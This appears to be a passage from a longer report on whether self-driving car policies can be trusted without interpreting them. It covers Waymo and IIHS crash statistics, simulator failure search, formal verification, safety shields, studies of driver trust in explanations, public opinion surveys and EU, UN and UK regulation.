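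Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that this is not yet enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Waymo therefore compares more common events:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
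|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about 3 crashes, while human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, Waymo's rate would be about 85% lower than the benchmark.

Waymo chose the method and did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and that others can check. The human benchmark comes from police reports for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%,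 rather than 82%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also favours Waymo. It examined about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. These judgments are somewhat subjective, and the result rests on 64 driverless crashes.

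The two studies differ on where Waymo does best. Waymo found a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). In the IIHS study, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The studies used different periods, types of crash and benchmarks, so the size of Waymo's advantage in any one city is much less certain than the existence of an advantage overall.

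Critics also question what the comparison measures. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's expensive, well-equipped cars are being compared with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Much of the advantage might then come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving decisions. This is a good objection to calling the policy superhuman, but a pedestrian benefits from the braking whichever component causes it. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped, so the record provides little evidence about safety elsewhere.

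Still, it substantially supports London's position. Outsiders don't know how Waymo trained its software, but they have good evidence that the whole system causes fewer injuries on these roads than human drivers do.

### What an update does to the record

Waymo drove about 50 million of these miles between the end of March and the end of June, or roughly 17 million a month. At that mileage and its average crash rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month or two. But it would have a crash with serious injuries only about once every five months, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for more than a year.

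Some faults would not appear in these figures. Waymo's school-bus fault had caused no known collisions by the time of the recall, and miles driven before the update that introduced it could not have revealed it.

Miles driven before an update remain informative if the update leaves the car's behaviour mostly unchanged, but a company needs a way to judge this. Routine tests may not be enough for a retrained network, as the taxi policies showed. Knowing which information the old and new networks use would help engineers decide how much of the earlier driving record still applies.

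### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator lets developers test each release before it reaches the road. Random tests waste most of their time on uneventful driving, so researchers have developed ways to search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance, a second agent controls the simulator's random events, such as a pedestrian's steps or errors in the sensors. It learns by reinforcement learning to find the most probable series of events $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in a failure:

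$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure}$$

Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian makes one extremely unusual leap, with a probability of 0.001, or if three independent, mildly unusual events coincide, each with a probability of 0.2. The three events have a combined probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the search favors them over the leap. The adversary that exposed the flaw in the car-following policy could choose any sequence of speeds within its limits, regardless of probability.

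Finding a likely failure does not show how often failures of all kinds occur. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) estimated the overall failure rate of openpilot in simulation. The version tested used neural networks for perception and a conventional planner, so the result is not evidence about a reinforcement learning policy, although the method treats any policy as a black box. Each simulation lasted up to ten seconds on a motorway with five other cars and varying weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

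If failures occur in one run out of 10,000, ordinary random sampling needs about a million runs to estimate the rate to within 10%. The researchers used a method called multilevel splitting instead:

1. The program simulates a batch of random scenes and records the shortest time to collision in each.
2. It sets a limit that only the more dangerous runs fall below, and notes what fraction of the batch they make up.
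3. It replaces the safer runs with copies of the dangerous ones and varies these copies slightly, in proportion to how likely each variation is in normal traffic.
4. It repeats the process with lower limits until it reaches 0.1 seconds, and then multiplies the fractions.

For example, if a tenth of the runs fell below the limit in each of four rounds, the estimated failure rate would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The researchers found roughly this rate for openpilot. Since a ten-second run covers about 200 metres, that is about one failure per 1,250 miles. They also trained another model on the failures they had found, which let them match the precision of random sampling with only about a hundredth as many simulations.

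This figure is a poor estimate of openpilot's failure rate on real roads. By 2019, openpilot had driven more than 10 million miles. One failure per 1,250 miles would mean about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Their simulation left out the radar that most of the cars had and the system that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Real drivers can also intervene. The researchers acknowledge that no search method can correct for unrealistic images or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

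The failures were still useful, particularly because the researchers could inspect the system's internal outputs. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera. The perception network correctly estimated high uncertainty in the position of the car ahead, but the planner did not allow enough for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car. The internal outputs suggested making the planner more cautious when perception uncertainty is high. Without them, the crash would have looked like a simple failure to see the car.

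A reinforcement learning agent's many failures during training also give clues about where it may fail later. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a classifier on an agent's training attempts to predict which new situations would cause a failure. They then ran the finished agent only in the situations predicted most likely to make it fail. Across a parking task in highway-env, a walking robot and a simulated car, this found 50% more failures than a method that generated many random situations and picked those most likely to cause failure.

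However, the search covered only situations that were also possible in training. In the parking task, it could change the car's starting position and direction, the target space and the positions of parked cars, but it could not add a child walking between them.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input within a stated range, including inputs that no test would ever try. Suppose a very small network receives the gap $d$ to the car ahead, as a number between 0 and 1, and computes a braking score $b$:

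$$h = \max(0,\, 2d - 1), \qquad b = 1 - h$$

An engineer wants to prove that $b$ is at least 0.5 whenever $d$ is at most 0.6. If $d$ is 0.5 or less, $h$ is 0 and the score is 1. If $d$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, $h$ is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.8. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many gaps up to 0.6, so the proof is complete.

Each ReLU, a common type of network unit, can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a verifier that avoids checking most of these combinations. It looks for an input that violates the stated property and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The property holds if Reluplex shows that no such input exists; otherwise, any input it finds gives the engineer a concrete example of a failure.

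Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn. The networks were trained to reproduce a large table that other researchers had computed by optimising decisions over time, so they approximate the solution to a problem much like those in reinforcement learning.

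One property was that, with another aircraft directly ahead and approaching, a network would never advise the drone to carry on as if there were no conflict. Reluplex proved this for nearly all the networks and found inputs that violated other properties, without anyone needing to understand how the networks reached their decisions.

The proofs assume that the five numbers are correct, and they cover single decisions rather than a whole flight. They also cover only the properties that someone has thought of. The highway policy, with 512 units and a table of vehicles as its input, might be small enough for a similar proof. The property to prove could be that speeding up never has the highest value when a car is less than 25 metres ahead and the gap is closing by at least 10 metres per second.

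Newer verifiers have proved limited properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but recent driving networks have hundreds of millions. Norden and colleagues also point out that checking common types of network is NP-hard, so the computing time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case.

Faster computers would not solve the problem of defining which inputs a proof must cover when those inputs are camera images. In ACAS Xu, "an aircraft is approaching from straight ahead" is a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels amount to "there is a pedestrian". Pedestrians differ in size, clothing and posture, and may be half hidden behind a van. An engineer could use another network to decide which images contain a pedestrian, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

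Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property, that the decision for a given image $x$ stays the same for every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x') = \pi(x)$$

This protects against faint noise. But if the pedestrian takes one step, some pixels change from coat to background or the reverse, usually by far more than $\varepsilon$, and the proof no longer applies.

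### Blocking unsafe actions

Developers can add a shield to a policy they can't interpret, instead of proving that the policy never chooses an unsafe action. The shield is a separate checker that blocks or replaces actions that break a stated safety rule, which can be written in a form people can read.

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a shield on a reinforcement learning policy with almost the same five actions as the highway policy. It uses a formula from Intel for the minimum safe distance between two cars. In a simplified form, the formula is

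$$d_{\min} = v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are how hard they brake, and $t$ is the rear car's reaction time. In the motorway scene, the speeds are 25 and 15 metres per second. If the rear car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8, the safe distance is 12.5 + 78.1 − 14.1, or about 77 metres. The actual gap is 25 metres, so the shield sets the probability of speeding up to zero.

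The shielded policy had no collisions in its simulated motorway tests, even when the researchers distorted its observations. Each trained agent drove at least 100 runs. By the same calculation as for miles, 100 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs would end in one. The researchers also tried the policy on a small real vehicle, but in an empty 8-by-8-metre space, so they could not test whether it avoids other traffic.

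The rule is readable, so anyone can see what it leaves out. When the car ahead is too close, the rule blocks speeding up but still lets the policy hold its speed, which in the motorway scene leads to a crash in 2.5 seconds. When a car behind is too close, the rule blocks slowing down. If a slow car is too close ahead and another is too close behind, the policy can therefore only hold its speed or change lanes, and the rule might block the lane changes too. The absence of collisions must be partly due to the policy and the simulated traffic, as well as the shield. He and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical guarantees of safety still need future research.

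A shield can also look further ahead. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute one from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a program calculates the risk of breaking the rule within the next $h$ steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s', h-1)$$

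Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, and the risk at $s'$ assumes that the agent then takes the safest available actions. If holding speed has a 10% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.5 and otherwise leads to safety, its risk is 0.05, and a shield with a limit of 0.01 would block it.

The resulting shield is usually a table with thousands of states, which can be nearly as hard to understand as the policy. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain it through small decision trees at three levels. In their example, a vehicle is four metres from an obstacle and is about to hold its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is less than five metres. The third shows that if the vehicle held its speed, it would be two metres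 from the obstacle after one step, and even braking could no longer prevent a collision. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the full shield.

A shield's explanations show why it blocked an action, but not why the policy chose that action. They also depend on the model of the environment. If the model omits pedestrians, or the perception system fails to report one, the shield will calculate a low risk and give a clear explanation for a dangerous decision.

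A shield can also hide a fault in the policy, as the rule-based backup did in the CW-Net cyclist test. Developers can reduce this problem by recording every time the shield intervenes and investigating why.

Developers can also look for weak points before choosing a shield. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to estimate the return and the risk of a policy's actions, without using the policy's weights. They used these estimates to find when an attack would do the most damage. At an attack rate of 50%, such attacks reduced one simulated agent's safety by about 72%. The researchers then improved the agent by adding a shield and a separate safe policy, without retraining the original policy.

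### Handing over when networks disagree

A shield needs a rule for what counts as dangerous. Zhou and colleagues instead tried to detect when a reinforcement learning policy has too little experience to be trusted, and then let a conventional planner take over. They trained ten networks to estimate action values, each from different starting weights and on a different random selection of the driving data. The networks should give similar estimates in familiar situations and disagree more in unfamiliar ones.

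At each decision, every network estimates whether the policy's action is better than the conventional planner's. The policy keeps control only if enough networks rate its action higher, the average estimate is also higher for its action, and the networks have trained often enough on similar situations. Otherwise, the conventional planner takes over. The planner considers seven paths and predicts where other cars will go, for instance by assuming they continue in a straight line. It then picks the best path without a predicted collision, or brakes if there is none.

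The researchers tested the system in CARLA on a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights. Its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training, and it did better than the baseline at every stage. The reinforcement learning policy alone did worse than the baseline until it had trained for about 120,000 steps.

In one run, the policy selected acceleration through the junction, but the networks' outputs differed widely and they had never been trained on a similar situation. The baseline planner braked, which let another turning car pass. Less than half a second later, the policy took over again and completed the turn.

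Even the best version failed in about 52 of 1,000 attempts. A failure was either a collision or a car that stood still for five seconds, and the published success rate does not separate the two. Neither did the reward, which was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either failure. The networks therefore learned to value a crash no lower than a five-second stop. A system that estimates its uncertainty accurately can still take unacceptable risks if it has learned the wrong values.

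The networks can also agree and be wrong. They start with different weights, but their data come from the same simulator, so they can all learn the same shortcut. When the system does hand over control to the baseline in an unfamiliar situation, the baseline may be no better prepared. For example, a planner that expects every car to continue straight will misjudge one that is about to turn.

### Where knowledge of the policy would help

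The follower policy, which crosses a junction when the car ahead moves instead of when the light turns green, illustrates how these methods could miss the same fault:

| Method | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|
| Counting miles | Yes, but only after crashes on the road |
| Searching a simulator | Only if the simulated car ahead can move off on red |
| Formal proof | Only if someone states that the car must never enter on red, and the traffic light is a readable input |
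| Shield | It prevents the crash if it checks the light itself, but developers learn of the fault only if they investigate its interventions |
| Ten networks | Probably not, because all of them can have learned the same cue |

Every method except the mileage count works only if someone has already thought of a car moving off on red, or at least of the rule it breaks. Inspecting the policy could give engineers that idea. If an engineer found that the policy's decision to move off depended on the movement of the car ahead, she could add the case to the simulator, specify the property for a verifier to check, and make sure that the shield checks the light.

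Krishnan could accept this, because the engineer still values the inspection only as a way of preventing crashes. The engineer needs to know whether the policy relies on a cue that can fail, and a partial inspection may be enough to find one. She does not need a full account of the policy or an explanation for each decision. But a partial inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, so she would still need the other tests.

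## Do explanations help people trust a self-driving car correctly?

An engineer can spend weeks inspecting a policy before release, but a driver supervising the car may have only seconds to decide whether to take the wheel, based on the car's behaviour and perhaps a message on a screen. Many researchers hope that explanations will help drivers make this decision. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that a lack of explainability impedes users' trust and slows the deployment of self-driving cars. But trusting a car more makes people safer only if the car drives safely enough to justify that trust.

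### More trust and better trust

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well a system performs in the situation at hand. Suppose a driver supervises a car through 100 difficult situations. The car would cope with 95 of them and would crash in the other 5 unless she took over. The following invented figures show how two explanations might affect her:

| | Relies on the car when it would cope (out of 95) | Relies on the car when it would crash (out of 5) |
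|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65 | 3 |
| Reassuring explanation | 85 | 4 |
| Informative explanation | 85 | 1 |

Both explanations make her rely on the car more often, and she might give them the same score in a trust questionnaire. But compared with no explanation, the reassuring one leads to one more crash and the informative one leads to two fewer. Measuring only average trust doesn't show this difference.

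Different people also need trust for different decisions. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel, so she mainly decides whether to ride, and a safety record may help her more than an explanation of a single manoeuvre. A supervising driver must continually decide whether to intervene. A safety driver does the same in a test car, but she expects faults and can report them. In the CW-Net tests, a low score for "close to cyclist" rightly made the safety driver more cautious about a planner that seemed to work perfectly. Engineers decide whether to release the car and, unlike anyone in a moving car, have time to check whether an explanation is faithful.

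### Showing people the critical moments

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested whether people could learn when to rely on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simple highway simulator, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The two crashed at similar rates, about once every 700 time steps for the longer-trained policy and once every 640 for the other. However, the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the longer-trained one handled.

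The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy's driving. They ranked the time steps by a form of state importance that compares the best action with the average one instead of the worst. They then sorted the top tenth into ten groups of similar scenes and picked the most critical scene from each, which gave ten "critical states" per policy.

The study divided sixty people recruited online into three groups. One group saw how each policy acted in its critical states, another saw how it acted in randomly chosen states, and the third watched a minute of each policy's driving. Everyone then looked at several new traffic scenes and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy.

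People who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. When asked directly, the critical-states group also tended to say they trusted the better policy more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The same group was also less inclined than the other two to take control from either policy. This may have been an improvement with the better policy, but with the worse one it meant relying more on a policy that failed in some of the scenes they were judging. Participants answered questions about still pictures, so the experiment does not show whether they would have intervened in time on a road.

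Another of the team's experiments suggests that people find it hard to notice what is missing. The researchers showed 72 people sets of critical states for policies that play Pong, and deliberately put mistakes into some sets. People's trust fell sharply when a policy made a wrong move in one of the states, but it did not fall significantly when the set left out an important kind of state, which implied that the policy did not treat it as important. People tended to take control more often after such omissions, but the evidence for this was weak.

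In a car, a missing state may be the more dangerous sign. As with state importance, a hazard the policy has never encountered may not rank as critical. The user would have to think of the hazard herself and notice that it was missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method demands considerable mental effort from users.

### What should a message contain?

A supervising driver has little time to study examples while the car is moving, so carmakers usually give her short messages. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared such messages in a driving simulator at Stanford University. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically for sudden obstacles. When it braked, one group heard the action ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

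Drivers who heard only the action drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. The difference is large, about 1.3 times the typical variation between drivers in the same group. The researchers suggest that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job.

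Drivers most liked the message that gave only the reason, but they drove no better with it than with no message. They drove most safely with the combined message, but it also made them anxious, possibly because it gave them too much to process at once. A carmaker that chose messages based on customer preference could therefore pick a less safe one.

Koo and colleagues measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only for running off the edge of the road. Testing six measures makes a chance result more likely than testing one. All the drivers were under 30. The researchers had programmed the braking themselves, so every message was true, and the study did not test explanations of a learned policy when those explanations might be wrong.

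*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, describes two experiments in a simulator and two on public roads. Messages given before the car acted reduced people's anxiety and increased their alertness and trust, but too much information overwhelmed them. The increase in alertness is encouraging for safety, but the increase in trust is harder to judge without knowing whether people also became better at recognising when the car needed help.

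Even a good message can come too late. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that handing control to a driver usually takes only a few seconds. In the motorway scene, the cars collide in 2.5 seconds. If the driver waits for a two-second spoken warning to finish, she has half a second left to brake.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people respond when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. In their online study, 232 people each watched videos of nine driving scenes made in the CARLA simulator. They saw each scene three times, with the same driving but a different explanation. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation gave the right action but said the reason was a cyclist. The third said the car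 was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would rely on the car rather than take control | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 36.5% | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.84 |

All these differences were highly significant. Confidence fell further when the action described in the wrong explanation would have caused a crash. Even with correct explanations, only about a third of the answers favoured relying on the car. The study did not include a version without explanations, so it cannot show whether correct explanations increased trust or left it unchanged.

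People who lost confidence in the driving were in one sense mistaken, because the car drove lawfully and well in every video. But a car that reports a pedestrian as a cyclist may have a fault in its perception that will matter later. The error is a reason for caution if the message comes from the same network that drives the car, but it may be weak evidence about the driving if a separate program generates plausible sentences. Passengers usually can't tell where the message comes from.

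The errors in this study were also easy to spot, because viewers could see the pedestrian and compare the different versions. People may not notice subtler errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Federico Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believed the system even when it was wrong. They also cite studies with conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance.

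The follower policy shows how a plausible but false explanation could do harm. Suppose a separate program displays "Light is green, moving off" whenever the car starts at a junction. The light really is green at 999 junctions out of 1,000, so the driver keeps finding the message correct and gradually stops checking it. At the other one, the car ahead turns right on red and the policy follows it into the crossing traffic. The message would have encouraged her to believe that the policy responds to the light. Without the message, she might have kept watching the light herself.

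### Too much trust in Autopilot

Drivers can come to trust a system too much even if nobody gives them a false explanation. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation into crashes involving Autopilot. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found recurring patterns in 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

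NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. This left a gap between what drivers expected from Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add controls and warnings, but NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether these were adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

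The name may have added to the confusion. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision.

Experience can have the same effect. Suppose a system needs the driver's help once every 1,000 miles, and she drives it 25 miles a day. On average, she will use it for 40 days before it needs her. By then her trust is reasonable given what she has seen, but too high for the situation she is about to meet. Explanations of the system's routine decisions would hardly correct this, since it has been making those decisions well. She may also not look at the explanations if she has stopped watching the road. She would benefit more from monitoring that detects her inattention, or from a clear statement of the conditions in which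 the system fails.

### What the public fears

Some Tesla drivers trusted Autopilot too much, but most Americans say they would be uneasy in a car with no driver. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would not be at all comfortable. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. Waymo's crash record suggests that many of the 65% underestimate how safe its cars are on the roads where they operate, although YouGov asked about driverless cars in general.

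In a YouGov comparison of eight countries, 73% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 44% of people in Singapore (Auto Express, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*).

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 72% of those who had ridden in one would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the others. Some of this difference probably existed before the ride, because people who distrust the cars are less likely to get into one. But 83% of riders in a survey by the research company Cox Automotive said their opinion had improved afterwards, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). About one in five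 of Cox's respondents had taken such a ride, compared with 5% to 7% in the other two surveys, so its sample may have been unusually familiar with the technology.

When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one driven by a person, people could choose as many answers as they liked. These were some of the results:

| Disadvantage | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Technical malfunctions | 59% |
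| Job losses for drivers | 59% |
| Difficulty handling unexpected situations | 53% |
| Lack of human assistance | 49% |
| Confusion about liability after accidents | 40% |
| Limited ability to change the route | 36% |
| Less privacy | 15% |

Londoners gave similar answers in a June 2026 poll published by the Greater London Authority. Their main concerns were how the cars would respond to unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* reported a British survey in which 17% of opponents were most concerned about the lack of human control and 12% about hacking and other cybersecurity threats.

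YouGov's list did not include "nobody can explain the car's decisions", so the survey does not measure how many people worry about opacity. The closest item is the fear of unexpected situations, or edge cases, but people can have that fear without knowing or caring how a neural network works. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports rising expectations of "safety and transparency", where "transparency" could equally mean explanations of driving decisions or openness about crashes.

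Survey questions about data mostly concern privacy, not which information a policy uses to make its decisions. Only 17% of Londoners would trust the companies to collect and analyse personal data. Among Americans, 26% saw greater privacy as an advantage of a driverless taxi, presumably because there is no driver to overhear them, while 15% saw less privacy as a disadvantage.

Many more people want manual control. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this as those who had not. Riding in one may therefore make people more comfortable without making them willing to give up control.

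## Is opacity what holds driverless cars back?

Most Americans want to be able to take over from a driverless car, but Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The public can ride in it in Austin and, since 19 November 2026, in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Services like this one are evidence against the claim by Atakishiyev and colleagues that a lack of explainability slows the deployment of self-driving cars. If opacity were the main obstacle, passengers would refuse to ride, or regulators would refuse permits, until companies could explain which information their policies use, but neither has happened where driverless cars now operate.

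### Who carries passengers without a driver?

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. By early September 2026 it was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), or 13 metropolitan areas by another count (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It had about 4,000 cars in August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In October it expanded five service areas by nearly 250 square miles in total (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state figures analysed by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

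In August, Baidu (2026) reported that its Apollo Go service had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a driver. The service had reached 28 cities, mostly in China. By October it was active in 30 cities and had driven about 34 million kilometres without a driver in the third quarter, according to *Baidu Aktie*, a German article for investors.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. It covers seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Tesla announced on 3 September that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), a distance Waymo's fleet covered about every two days in the spring. Outsiders also have to be careful about what counts as unsupervised, since Bonk notes that some earlier Tesla rides that looked driverless had remote human drivers.

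Most cars with automated driving features still need a human driver. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that private owners use is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot. In the EU, use generally stops at Level 3, according to Simmons & Simmons. European law now also permits supervised systems that overtake without input from the driver. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) calls these systems "Level 2++".

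Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Liberal.gr's *Waymo*). Nobody found a way to interpret a large driving network in that time, so driverless cars could clearly be deployed without one. Growth might have been faster if the policies had been interpretable.

### What European and UN rules ask for

European regulators do not demand explanations beyond those required in the United States, so regulation does not make opacity a greater obstacle in Europe. EU Regulation 2022/1426 has let manufacturers apply for approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, though as adopted it covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type per year.

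Eriksson examined how this regulation deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. He found that it limits each system to an operational design domain. Authorities then test how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios, instead of checking how its components work. Assessment continues through testing on public roads and monitoring after sale, so testing and deployment are no longer clearly separate.

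The follower policy, which sets off when the car ahead moves, shows how these measures work together. In a German city where nobody may turn right on red, it would drive safely and could pass every scenario. If the company extended the domain to another German city, where a green-arrow sign allows the turn at some junctions, the policy could follow a turning car into crossing traffic. The authority would prevent this only if it added the sign to its scenarios. Otherwise, monitoring would reveal the fault only after it had put someone in danger.

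Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects of a real-world experiment. Regulators also monitor medicines after approving them, so learning from use is not wrong in itself. But unlike patients, who can refuse a new drug, pedestrians have no say in which cars use their streets.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum took the same general approach on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use (ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first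 ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, describes the rules as technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A driving system that follows written rules and one that uses an opaque network therefore have to meet the same performance requirements.

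A company preparing a safety case has a reason to inspect its network, because evidence about which cues the policy uses would strengthen the argument. But the company can also support the argument with miles driven, simulations and shields. Approval files describe what a system is meant to do, and engineers can write that description even if none of them can interpret the network.

Accounts differ on when the UN rules take effect. ERTICO and WAM expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, but in AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal, gives January 2027. His date is more plausible for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, because new regulations under it usually take about half a year to enter into force. These countries will accept each other's approvals. The United States,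 Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output, but it does not apply this duty directly to systems covered by vehicle approval law. It only obliges the European Commission to take the duty into account when it writes new vehicle rules. European vehicle law could therefore require explainability later.

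### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent further harm, not to assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

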